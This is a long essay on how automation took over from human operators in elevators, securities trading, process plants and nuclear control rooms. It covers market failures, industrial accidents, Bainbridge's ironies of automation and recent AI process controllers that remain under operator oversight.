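Some passengers were more afraid of each other than of the machine. Martin Dwyer, the president of the Chicago local, said operators could have prevented robberies and even murders in apartment buildings. Ten years later, some young women in New York refused to enter a car until several other people had boarded. No police figures showed that automatic elevators had increased crime, but the operator had been a witness and a person in charge, and better controls did not fill either role. Some newer buildings gave the job to the doorman, who watched the elevators on television screens in the lobby.

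### The stop button, the telephone and the voice

Most of the features that supposedly calmed passengers after 1945 were decades older. Otis's January 1902 brochure for its home elevator shows a stop button and a small girl on tiptoe pressing a button in the car. According to Elevator World's *Elevator Car Equipment in the Early 20th Century*, telephones were appearing in elevator cars early in the century, partly for emergencies. If buttons, telephones and pictures of children were enough to win public trust, they should have done so long before the strike. Gray told Goldstein he knew of no buttons that manufacturers had added to reassure riders.

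These devices also had a practical use, because passengers without an operator needed some way to stop the car and call for help. They did not cover every emergency. Evacuation plans from the early 1950s relied on operators to follow a schedule, and assigned a guard to self-service elevators.

Recorded voice messages were new to elevators when Westinghouse introduced its "Phantom Voice" in 1954, in one of ten automatic elevators at the National Distillers Building in New York. Otis followed with "Elevoice" in 1955. Tape or a magnetic drum in the machine room played short messages through a loudspeaker in the car, telling passengers to press a button or let go of the door. One message began "Be calm". An engineering magazine described the Otis version as a way to reduce confusion, which is a different problem from fear.

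A talking elevator beside nine silent ones would have made a good experiment, but the reports that Gray collected describe the messages and machinery without comparing how passengers behaved. The voice may have helped nervous riders, but elevators without operators had already been running in Dallas for four years without it.

### The one occupation that disappeared

Bessen found that, of the occupations in the 1950 census, only the elevator operator disappeared largely because of automation. He used a published mapping from the 1950 job titles to those of later censuses. Because the census merges occupations into broader groups when they become too small, he examined every title that officials had renamed or combined, then judged why the occupation had declined. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* reports that 32 occupations disappeared because demand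 fell and five because their technology became obsolete.

The result depends on how Bessen classified the causes. He attributes the loss of telegraph operators to obsolescence because customers stopped wanting the service, whereas people still wanted to ride elevators. He also excludes cases where work shifted to the customer, but pressing a button adds almost nothing to passengers' work, since they used to tell the operator which floor they wanted.

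Bessen's distinction between partial and complete automation explains why the elevator operator's job lasted so long and then vanished. As long as each car needed someone to close the doors, a building with more elevators needed more operators, however little skill the work required. Once the doors and dispatching were automatic, more elevators created no work for operators.

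## Trading floors and speed beyond human reaction

An elevator operator who took an extra second to close the doors cost passengers only that second. On a financial exchange, a second can decide who gets a trade and who takes a loss. The argument from speed starts from this difference and has four steps:

- Traders and exchanges compete for the same trades.
- The fastest one wins.
- People cannot react as fast as machines.
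- A firm or exchange that needs a person to act on each trade therefore loses business to rivals that do not.

People need about a fifth of a second to press a button when a light comes on, while trading computers respond in millionths of a second. *U.S. Exchanges Handle Record Volumes* (Basar, 2026) reports that the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) recently processed more than a trillion messages in one day. Averaged over a six-and-a-half-hour session, that is about 43 million a second, far too many for anyone to approve one by one. But the fastest trader wins only under some rules for matching buyers with sellers, and an exchange can lose its business for reasons unrelated to reaction time.

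### From shouted bids to the order book

Under open outcry, traders stood in a pit, shouted prices and signalled with their hands until someone accepted. The NYSE assigned each stock to a specialist, who kept a list of customers' orders, ran the opening and closing auctions, and bought or sold with their firm's money when nobody else would. Specialists were one kind of market maker, a trader who offers both to buy and to sell. Market makers buy at a slightly lower price than they sell and earn the difference, called the spread.

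An electronic order book replaces the pit with a computer that stores every offer. It ranks them by price and then by time of arrival, so the earlier of two equal bids trades first. This automates order matching. People can still decide what to buy and type in the order, as they did on the first electronic exchanges. Computers later took over many of those decisions.

A slow trader can lose money on offers left in the order book. Suppose a stock is worth $50.00, and a market maker offers to buy 1,000 shares at $49.99 or sell 1,000 at $50.01. An ordinary customer who accepts either offer gives the market maker a profit of one cent a share, or $10. Then news raises the stock's value to $50.10. A rival's computer reads the news and buys the 1,000 shares at $50.01 within a millisecond. The market maker, working by hand, tries to withdraw the offer a second later, but has already sold the shares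 for nine cents less than they are now worth, a loss of $90.

That one trade wipes out the profit from nine ordinary ones. If the market maker earns h per share on an ordinary trade, news moves the price by J, and a fraction p of trades hit an outdated quote, the average profit per share is

(1 − p)h − p(J − h) = h − pJ.

With h at one cent and J at ten cents, the market maker breaks even when one trade in ten hits an outdated quote. If one in five does, h must rise to two cents, which means quoting $49.98 and $50.02. A faster rival who usually withdraws outdated quotes in time can keep quoting $49.99 and $50.01, and customers will trade with that rival instead.

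The argument from speed works well for market makers in a continuous order book. Speed matters less to a pension fund selling ten million shares over a day, which mainly wants to avoid pushing the price down. In an auction that collects orders for several minutes and trades them all at one price, a millisecond rarely matters except at the deadline.

### London's floor and Frankfurt's screens

The best-known defeat of a trading floor had little to do with reaction time. Bund futures are contracts to buy or sell German government bonds at a set price on a later date. The London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE) began trading them by open outcry in 1988. In November 1990 the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB), an electronic exchange in Frankfurt, launched an almost identical contract. Cantillon and Yin (2007) reconstructed the contest from the exchanges' archives in *How and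 When Do Markets Tip?*, and Callaway (1998) reported its last months for The Independent in *Battle of the bourses*.

| Date | LIFFE's share | DTB's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-July 1991 | Just over 80% | Almost 20% | Cantillon and Yin |
| 1992–1996 | About 70% | About 30% | Cantillon and Yin |
| About June 1997 | 75% | 25% | Callaway |
| End of 1997 | About half | About half | Cantillon and Yin |
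| June 1998 | 10% | 90% | Callaway |

Faster technology was not enough to make DTB's share grow steadily. The share stayed at about 30% for five years, and even the first gains came only after leading German banks had agreed to act as market makers there. Traders prefer a market where many others trade, because they can buy or sell large amounts without moving the price much. This protects an established exchange even from a cheaper rival. Earlier research that Cantillon and Yin cite found similar trading costs on the two exchanges around 1995, but trades in London were more than twice as large. Business also tended to move to the London floor when prices were volatile, the opposite of what we would expect if traders chose an exchange for its speed.

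Until 1994 a firm needed an office in Germany to trade on DTB's screens. A European directive that came into force in January 1996 let firms licensed in one member state trade in the others, and the US futures regulator allowed DTB terminals in America the following month. DTB opened access points in Amsterdam, Chicago and Zurich. LIFFE could not offer remote access to its trading pits, because its members needed staff in London.

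DTB was also cheaper to use. A broker at a screen could talk to a client and enter the order, whereas open outcry needed a second broker on the floor. In September 1997 both exchanges waived their transaction fees, and in 1998 DTB offered LIFFE's members free computers and software. LIFFE moved its remaining Bund trading to screens that August and soon gave up open outcry altogether.

Cantillon and Yin traced the memberships of 578 financial groups and found that DTB had won mainly by attracting newcomers. Of 361 groups that belonged to neither exchange at the start, 285 joined DTB, though the economists say their method overstates this by about 50. At most 75 groups that already belonged to LIFFE joined DTB as well or switched to it. The economists call their results preliminary, and they had no data on how much each member traded, so firms that belonged to both exchanges could have moved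 much of the business in the final months.

LIFFE's ownership may also have slowed its response. LIFFE belonged to its members, whose staff worked in the pits, while DTB's members had no shares or votes in their exchange. Cantillon and Yin do not test whether ownership had this effect.

### New York's hybrid market and Chicago's pits

In New York, regulation made speed a condition for competing. In 2005, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Regulation NMS, a set of rules for stock trading. Its Rule 611 generally forbids an exchange to carry out a trade at a worse price than another exchange is showing, but it protects only prices that computers can access immediately. If a specialist offered a stock by hand at $50.00 and an electronic exchange offered it at $50.02, the electronic exchange could still carry out the trade at $50.02.

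The NYSE therefore had a strong reason to automate its quotes. In March 2006 it changed from an association of members into a company with outside shareholders, and two weeks later the SEC approved its Hybrid Market in an *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change* (2006). Customers could now trade automatically against the specialist's quotes, and the time a typical order took fell from about ten seconds to less than one. Member firms cut their floor staff, and the exchange closed parts of the floor. In 2008, after a filing published in a *Notice of Filing* (2008), designated market makers replaced the specialists. The market makers kept special duties at the opening and the close but, unlike the specialists, did not see incoming orders before everyone else.

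On 11 June 2026, the SEC proposed repealing Rule 611, arguing in *Proposed Rescission of Rules 611 and 610(e)* (2026) that this would cut costs and leave more to competition. Comments closed on 17 August, according to Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026). Gayed (2026) reports in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, an investment newsletter, that an SEC official expects the rule to end in the first quarter of 2027. Repeal would remove the legal disadvantage of slow quotes, but it is unlikely to bring back manual trading, because fast computers would still trade against outdated quotes before people could update them.

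Chicago's futures exchanges ran screens beside their pits for more than two decades and let customers choose between them. Their owner, CME, closed most of the futures pits in July 2015. By then the pits handled only 1% of its futures volume, according to a letter from its chief executive quoted in NexusFi's *Electronic vs Open Outcry Futures Trading*, a page on a traders' website. Some floor traders still objected that the screens could not handle certain combinations of trades, such as buying soybeans and selling soybean oil and meal in unusual proportions (Gousgounis and Onur, 2016).

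Options gave floor traders more of this complicated work. An option is a right to buy or sell at a set price, and one order may combine several options with different prices and dates. No order book holds offers for every combination, but a broker can ask a crowd of traders for a price. CME was still doing about 10% of its business on its floors when it closed them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, according to the Reuters report *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*. In 2021, CME permanently closed most of the remaining pits but kept one for options on short-term interest rates.

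### New York without a floor

On 23 March 2020 the NYSE closed its trading floor after two people there tested positive for COVID-19. Electronic trading continued, and the floor partly reopened on 26 May. The closure was an unusually good test of what floor traders contributed because the exchange had sent them home for a reason unrelated to their performance.

*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compares NYSE stocks with similar stocks on Nasdaq, which has no trading floor. Its difference-in-differences design subtracts the change in the Nasdaq stocks from the change in the NYSE stocks. For example, if spreads widened by ten units on the NYSE and seven on Nasdaq, the estimated effect of the floor's closure would be three units.

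By this measure, spreads widened and prices became less accurate without the floor. Pricing errors, temporary departures from a stock's estimated value, rose by 2–6%, according to UB School of Management's *Not so fast, robots*. An early version of the paper, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, found the largest effects around the opening and closing auctions, when trading is least routine. Brogaard and his colleagues compared two stages of the reopening and concluded that meeting in person helps traders pass on information. Roesch adds that clients can give a broker some discretion in carrying out an order.

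Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, found that the same closure generally improved the closing auction. This auction sets each stock's official price for the day, which investment funds use to value their holdings. In the last minutes of trading, exchanges publish a predicted price and volume to help investors decide whether to take part. Ordinary NYSE orders had to arrive by 3:50 p.m., but floor brokers could enter or cancel theirs until ten seconds before 4:00. The published predictions left out the brokers' orders until 3:55.

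Before the closure, 56% of the volume that would eventually trade was already matched just before 3:55. That share rose to 84% while the floor was closed and fell to 55% after it reopened, with no comparable change on Nasdaq. During the closure, the predicted price was also more than one percentage point closer to the final price.

In one contrary result, final NYSE prices moved about four basis points further from the last price before the auction, relative to Nasdaq, while the floor was closed. Hu and Murphy suggest that the closure may not have been the cause, because the difference only partly disappeared after the floor reopened. If the auction had mispriced the stocks, the moves would also have been more likely to reverse overnight, but they were not.

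The two studies are compatible because the closure took away both the brokers' judgment and their exclusive right to send late orders. Hu and Murphy's results are mostly about that right, which the exchange could abolish or give to everyone without closing the floor. Brogaard and his colleagues offer better evidence that the people themselves were useful. But the designated market makers kept working off the floor, so the study did not test a market without people. The closure also came during one of the most turbulent periods in decades, so the effect may differ in calm markets.

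Older evidence also favours the floor. *The Economic Value of a Trading Floor* (Handa, Schwartz and Tiwari, 2004) measured trading costs on the American Stock Exchange at −3.06 basis points for floor trades and 4.43 for automated ones. A negative cost means that the price afterwards moved in the customer's favour. Floor trades cost less for orders of every size, but brokers may have chosen to handle the orders that gained most from their attention.

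Even if people on the trading floor improved prices, the benefit was probably too small or too hard to see for customers to pay to keep more of them. The Reuters report cites an industry group's analysis that found no significant drop in the NYSE's market share while its trading floor was closed.

The NYSE had other reasons to keep its floor. Hu and Murphy estimate that fees on the brokers' late orders brought it an extra $52–101 million in 2018. The floor is also good publicity. In Quartz's *Why the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) still has human brokers*, the head of a small company recalls that the company's shares rose 60% when its ticker flashed on the floor's screens.

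The people who remain do less than they used to. Since July 2021 the closing auction has excluded orders that floor brokers deliver by voice (SEC, 2021). A 2023 filing with the SEC describes the designated market makers' special role as running openings, closes and restarts after a halt. The NYSE was still issuing a daily market update from its floor in November 2026. The options exchange Cboe also still has a trading floor, and opened a visitor centre there in December 2026 (Traders Magazine, *Cboe Enhances Trading Floor Visitor Experience*, 2026).

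### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company had begun selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The program finished in about 20 minutes. The company had sold as many contracts once before, partly by hand, and that sale had taken more than five hours.

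At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the futures began to recover, but many shares kept falling because firms had switched off their trading programs. Some sold for a penny. The SEC and the US futures regulator reconstructed this sequence, but economists still disagree about how much the fund's order contributed.

When a price moved too sharply, the NYSE's Hybrid Market suspended automatic trading so that floor staff could look for buyers. It did so in many stocks that afternoon, which protected prices on the NYSE. But other exchanges stayed open, and Rule 611 let them ignore the NYSE's slow quotes. Regulators responded with trading pauses that apply on every exchange at once.

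Knight Capital, a large US stock-trading firm, lost control of its software two years later. Its technicians had installed a new program on seven of eight servers but missed the last, which still held obsolete code. On the morning of 1 August 2012, customers' orders activated that code, which kept sending new orders because it could not detect that earlier ones had been filled. In 45 minutes Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks and lost about $460 million.

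Knight's staff were present and had the authority to stop the system. Before the market opened, the system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the trading, staff removed the new program from the seven servers where it was working. This activated the old code on those servers as well and increased the losses. The staff were close to being operators in name only, because they did not understand the fault in time to correct it.

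US brokers already had to run automatic checks on orders before sending them to an exchange. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate checks, and exchanges began offering kill switches. The main safeguards now leave people to choose limits in advance:

| Safeguard | What the system does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Rejects orders that are too large or exceed a firm's credit | The largest order and total exposure |
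| Price band for one stock | Blocks trades too far from the recent average; trading pauses for five minutes if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds | The width of the band and how trading restarts |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | Stops all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13%, and for the day if it falls 20% | The thresholds |
| Kill switch | Cancels a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones | When to use it, or the loss that triggers it |

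Most of these safeguards, like the automatic shutdown of a reactor, act faster than a person could. People have more time to set the limits, but they can still set them badly. On 24 August 2015, the price bands triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses, and the missing prices made it harder to value funds that held the paused shares.

### Cancelling trades and absorbing losses

Exchanges can cancel trades after a malfunction, which may have made it easier to accept markets where nobody approves each order. After the flash crash, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, at prices more than 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. Someone who sold at 55% below the 2:40 p.m. price still took the loss. Cancellation can also hurt traders who did nothing wrong. If a trader buys shares cheaply and resells them, and the exchange then cancels only the purchase, the trader must find other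 shares to deliver. Fear of this can drive buyers away during a crash, when sellers most need them.

Exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, so most of its trades stood and its shareholders bore the loss. Within days, other investors put in $400 million in return for most of the company, and a competitor merged with it the following year.

When one exchange fails, traders may also be able to use others. A software fault stopped trading on the NYSE for over three hours on 8 July 2015, and other exchanges took over much of its trading. SEC (2016) found that total volume in NYSE-listed stocks was well within the normal range that day.

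Little evidence suggests that these protections led exchanges to remove people. DTB won Bund futures trading through access and low costs, and the NYSE automated its quotes under pressure from Rule 611 and its rivals. The protections better explain why regulators responded to the failures of 2010 and 2012 by tightening automatic limits rather than requiring a person to approve each trade. Investors lost money in both failures, but nobody died, and the rest of the market could absorb the damage. The market might not have absorbed Knight's losses if the firm had taken longer to stop its system. At the same rate, a full trading day would have cost Knight about $4 billion, ten times what its rescuers put in.

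## Process plants and the human as backup

Nobody can recover a cloud of gas that has escaped from a refinery, whereas an exchange can cancel a bad trade. Refineries and chemical plants are process plants, which heat, mix and separate a continuous flow of material. Computers have controlled parts of them since 1959, yet operators still staff the control rooms day and night, and others walk the site.

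The usual argument for keeping these operators is that a person makes the best fallback. Designers cannot foresee every fault, and an experienced person can often work out what to do in a case that nobody planned for. A plant should therefore be safer with someone ready to take over. The argument also depends on the often unstated assumption that a person who has spent months watching a machine can still take over from it in time.

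### How a plant divides control

Liquid flows into a vessel through one pipe and out through another. A sensor measures the level, and a controller adjusts the outlet valve to hold it steady. If the level rises too far, an alarm sounds and an operator looks for the cause. If it keeps rising, a separate shutdown system closes the inlet without waiting for anyone. If pressure still builds up, it pushes open a spring-loaded relief valve, and the contents escape to a flare, a tall burner that disposes of them.

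| Layer | What acts | Time it needs | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Control computer and valves | Seconds | Choose targets; take over by hand |
| Alarm and response | Operator | Usually ten minutes or more | Find the cause and correct it |
| Automatic shutdown | Separate sensors, logic and valves | Seconds | Test it; shut down earlier if they see trouble |
| Relief | A spring or a disc that bursts | Almost none | Inspect and maintain it |

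Machines already make the fastest and most safety-critical decisions in process plants. People handle faults that the controller cannot correct, and start-up, when temperatures and flows are far from their normal values. They also weigh trade-offs, such as whether to keep running with a leaking pump until a spare arrives. An automatic shutdown is a crude remedy because it stops production, and restarting a large unit can take days and is dangerous.

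Operators' wages are small compared with the cost of a stoppage. Filling one control-room post around the clock takes about five people. If each costs $150,000 a year, the post costs $750,000 a year. A refinery that processes 200,000 barrels a day and earns $10 on each makes $2 million a day, so the post pays for itself if it prevents nine hours of lost production a year. These figures are illustrative, but a refinery owner clearly has less to gain from removing an operator than the owner of an office building did.

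### What the operator adds to the calculation

Engineers estimate how often an accident will get past every layer with a layer-of-protection analysis. They start with the frequency of the initiating event and multiply it by the probability that each layer fails. Suppose, for illustration, that the vessel's level control fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The operator fails to deal with the alarm one time in ten, and the shutdown system fails one time in a hundred. Leaving out the relief valve, the vessel overfills

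0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year,

or once in 10,000 years. Without the operator the result is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or once in 1,000 years. The operator's response is a credited human action, one that the safety analysis counts on, and it makes the accident ten times rarer. The shutdown system makes it a hundred times rarer.

A shutdown system that failed only one time in a thousand would give the same accident rate without an operator. Engineers can build one by duplicating sensors and valves and testing them often, so the calculation alone doesn't justify keeping a person. But the operator also prevents shutdowns. The operator deals with nine alarms out of ten, so the system has to act only once in a hundred years instead of once in ten. In a plant with 100 such hazards, that means one shutdown a year instead of ten.

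Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose half of the shutdown system's failures come from a faulty level sensor that also feeds the alarm. When that sensor fails, the shutdown system does not act and the operator gets no alarm. The chance that both layers fail is then about 0.005 + (0.1 × 0.005) = 0.0055, instead of 0.001, and the vessel overfills about once in 1,800 years. The operator reduces the accident rate by less than half, instead of by nine-tenths.

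People can also make layers depend on each other. An operator who caused the problem by opening the wrong valve may not recognise the mistake when the alarm sounds, so analysts hesitate to count on that person to correct it. One disturbance can also set off so many alarms that the operator's chance of failing is far higher than one in ten.

### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales. Staff shut down most of the affected units but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter fuels. A valve at the outlet of one of its vessels had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the vessel and eventually escaped into the flare system, where it overfilled a drum meant to catch liquid before it reached the flare.

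About five hours after the storm, the drum's outlet pipe broke and released some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded. Twenty-six people were injured, none seriously, and rebuilding cost about £48 million. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. No one can read an alarm, judge its importance and correct its cause in that time. If we set the operator's chance of failure to 1 in the earlier calculation, the accident rate returns to 0.001 a year, the same as with nobody in the control room.

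Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigated and found too many alarms, poorly prioritized, and displays that gave no overview of the process. Engineers had also modified the drum's pumps. The original system emptied the drum quickly and automatically, but after the change someone had to intervene to empty it that fast.

The HSE recommended that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator responding to an ordinary control-system alarm. It also wanted displays that compared the amount of material entering and leaving, training for work under stress, and clear guidance on when to shut down. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, draws similar lessons. It wants no more alarms than an operator can monitor, a documented response for each alarm, and a formal hazard analysis of every modification. It also wants rapid pumping to start promptly when the level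 in a flare drum is critically high.

The investigators wanted to automate one emergency task and give operators better support for the others. More automation could have emptied the drum, but the operators also had hours in which they could have stopped the cracker. They kept trying to save the unit instead of shutting it down, and plants employ operators to make that kind of choice.

### Bainbridge's ironies

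Eleven years before the explosion, Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had explained why people make poor backups for machines that usually work. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied process control. Her argument has five premises:

- Designers automate the tasks they can specify. The operator gets whatever is left, which includes the cases nobody knew how to automate.
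- Manual skill fades without practice. Skilled operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners overshoot and correct repeatedly. After long enough spent monitoring, an expert may control the plant like a beginner.
- Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades. People retrieve it easily only if they use it often, and they acquire it by acting and seeing the results.
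- Awareness of the plant's current state takes time to build. Operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called to an emergency does not have that time.
- People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites experiments by Norman Mackworth as evidence that even a motivated person cannot watch a nearly unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour.

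Operators usually take over when something is wrong, so they need more skill than ordinary work requires, but they have had less practice. Bainbridge concludes that automation gives the operator a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control". She adds that the first supervisors of automatic plants were former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have.

Adding alarms only moves the problem, because someone must notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators write down readings does not help much, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can even hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She links this to the value people place on skill, in a job that was otherwise boring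 but carried a lot of responsibility.

Bainbridge still recommends automatic shutdown where stopping a process is simple and cheap. If the process can safely wait several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. A process that can fail within seconds, as in a nuclear reactor, needs a reliable automatic response and should not be built without one if the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The hard cases are processes that must continue while someone finds the fault, such as flying an aircraft.

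### Evidence and remedies

Experiments support most of these premises, but the one about attention is too strong. Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% in the first half hour and 26–28% in each later one, so their attention declined early and then levelled off. A watcher who still catches nearly three-quarters of the signals is useful as a backup, but far too unreliable to be the only protection.

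In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and 82% when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers who only had to monitor the engines caught nearly all the failures. This suggests that the others missed failures partly because they chose to look elsewhere, and a control-room operator supervising several units also has to choose where to look.

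In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at taking over when it failed. The loss was greatest when the machine chose actions as well as analysing information. Many of these experiments used volunteers who had practised for only hours or days, so they are weak evidence of what happens to an expert's skill over years.

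A 2025 study of Polish colonoscopy clinics followed experienced doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients. Afterwards, they did so in 22% of patients when working without it. Patients were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed, but the result is what Bainbridge's premise about skill predicts.

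Simulators are the most direct remedy for operators' lack of practice. Bainbridge says a primitive simulator can teach operators how a process behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that its makers have not imagined, so operators also need practice in solving unfamiliar problems. They are kept to handle cases that procedures do not cover, so training them only to follow procedures defeats the purpose. Operators of the best automatic systems may need the most training, since they learn the least on the job.

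Better displays would have helped at Milford Haven, where a simple balance could have shown more liquid entering the vessel than leaving it. But an operator who relies on a computer display may not know what to do if it fails during an emergency. Bainbridge also suspected that people learn less about a plant when the display processes the information for them.

Adaptive automation shifts work between person and machine as conditions change. In one experiment Bainbridge reviews, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. This suggests automating tasks only when the workload is high. In 1996, Parasuraman and two colleagues tested another version, in which people took over an automated task for ten minutes before it was automated again. Afterwards, these people noticed more of the machine's failures. A plant could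 do the same by having operators run a unit by hand for part of each shift, though the unit would run somewhat less efficiently.

Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### Plants without resident operators

Some process plants have no operator on site for most of the day or year. Air separation plants cool air until it becomes liquid and then split it into oxygen, nitrogen and argon. In 2017 the French company Air Liquide opened a centre near Lyon to run 22 of its French production units remotely. Power companies have run small hydroelectric stations without resident staff for generations.

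These plants are easier to leave unattended than a refinery. Air needs no delivery and varies little, while crude oil differs from one cargo to the next. If an air separation plant stops, tanks of liquid gas can supply customers for a while. A hydroelectric station can close the gates to its turbine and leave the water in the reservoir. In a refinery, each unit feeds others, so stopping one can upset the rest. Liquid oxygen can cause violent explosions and a reservoir can flood a valley, so low danger does not explain the difference.

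The Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri, which its owner ran remotely, released such a flood. The plant pumped water up to a mountaintop reservoir at night and let it down to generate power by day. In December 2005 the pumps kept running after the reservoir was full. The pipe that held the reservoir's level sensors had come loose, so the sensors read too low, and the backup sensors sat too high to stop the pumps in time. The wall gave way and more than a billion gallons poured down the mountain, sweeping away a park superintendent's house and injuring his family.

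An operator beside the reservoir might have seen water running over the wall. But people at the company had known about the loose pipe for weeks and postponed the repair. A correctly placed backup sensor would have stopped the pumps without anyone there.

On offshore platforms, safety can be a reason to remove people. Workers live beside the hazard and usually travel by helicopter, which is also dangerous. Oseberg H, a Norwegian platform that began production in 2018, has no living quarters or helicopter deck. Operators control its wells from another platform, and its owner, Equinor, planned only one or two maintenance visits a year. Few jobs on Oseberg H need a person because it sends its oil and gas elsewhere for processing, and the more complicated work still happens on a staffed platform.

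Most of these plants are only partly automated. Their operators have moved to distant control rooms, where they still start equipment, answer alarms and send out crews. One person can supervise several sites because each rarely needs attention, but a storm that disturbs them all could overload that person, as a flood of alarms does.

### AI at the controls

In recent trials, AI has done some of the work that earlier controllers could not do. At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators had to work two valves by hand on a column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Changes in the weather kept upsetting the liquid level. The Japanese control company Yokogawa trained an AI on a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a score. At first, operators entered the values the AI recommended. After that stage, the AI moved the valves itself.

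The AI controlled the two valves for 35 days without a break, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, according to Yokogawa (2023). After a maintenance stop it ran for most of another year, and the plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, formally adopted it. The AI used 40% less steam to hold the level than manual control had, and operators no longer had to adjust the valves.

The plant kept its operators. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff say they can stop the AI and return to the ordinary control system, and the plant has separate safety equipment. During the 35 days, operators were nervous because the AI moved the valves in ways they had not thought of, and they called a colleague several times to ask whether they could switch it off. They later grew comfortable with it. The interviews come from the vendor, but they describe the difficulty Bainbridge predicted, that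 people would have to judge a controller whose choices they could not follow.

In a larger project at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several AI agents control the removal of acid gases. In early results, the process used 10–15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity, and operators intervened far less often (Yokogawa, 2025). The agents work through the existing control system so that its safety functions still apply. In November 2026, Yokogawa made AI functions standard in CENTUM, its main control system for process plants (Yokogawa, 2026).

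Honeywell, an American competitor, is also automating the response to faults. In January 2026, the petrochemical company Borouge announced that it had completed a proof of concept at its Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi (*Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility*, 2026). Honeywell says that in early pilots the software predicted abnormal events 5–10 minutes before an alarm (*Honeywell pushes industrial automation toward "autonomous control rooms" with Borouge Pilot*, Indian Chemical News, 2026). With that warning, an operator who would otherwise have ten minutes to respond would have 15–20, or the software could act first.

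Honeywell's plan keeps operators but gives each a wider range of responsibilities, so a plant might eventually need fewer. The company presents its software, Experion Cognition, as an answer to the retirement of experienced staff. *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026) reports the company's claim that less experienced operators will be able to run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. They may manage while the software works, but if it fails, the plant will depend on people who never had to learn what the veterans knew.

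## Nuclear control rooms and human action in the safety case

A refinery's owner can mostly decide how many people to put in the control room, but a nuclear plant's licence sets a minimum. That minimum comes largely from the safety case, the analysis an owner presents to show that the plant can withstand a list of possible accidents. The argument for it has four steps:

- A regulator licenses a reactor only if the analysis shows that each accident on the list stays within safety limits.
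- For most existing reactors, the analysis counts on operators to do certain things, such as isolating a leak.
- These credited human actions are worth something only if a qualified person is sure to be there in time.
- The licence must therefore require that person.

Suppose an accident requires three jobs of 20 minutes each, all within half an hour. One operator can finish only one of them in time, so the plant needs three operators on every shift, even if the accident never happens. If engineers redesign the plant to extend the deadline to 90 minutes, one operator can do all three jobs with half an hour to spare. If the equipment does the jobs itself, the plant doesn't need an operator for them.

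### What a reactor does by itself

Automatic systems protect reactors against the fastest dangers. Several independent sets of sensors measure the pressure, temperature and power. When enough sets show that a limit has been crossed, the protection system releases the control rods, which drop into the core within seconds and stop the nuclear chain reaction. Engineers call this a trip. Operators can also trip the reactor by hand, but the automatic trip requires no action from them.

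The fuel still gives off heat after a trip, so someone or something must keep water moving through the core for the reactor to stay safe. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power produces about 200 immediately after a trip and about 15 a day later. If the pressure falls, which suggests a leak, emergency pumps start automatically and force water in.

Operators start the reactor, change its power, test safety equipment and prepare systems for maintenance. After a trip, they check that the automatic equipment has worked and bring the plant to a stable, cool state. They must do more in some accidents, such as when a tube breaks in a steam generator, where hot reactor water boils a separate supply of water. Radioactive water then leaks into the steam system. At many plants, operators must work out which generator is leaking, close its valves and lower the reactor's pressure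 until the leak stops.

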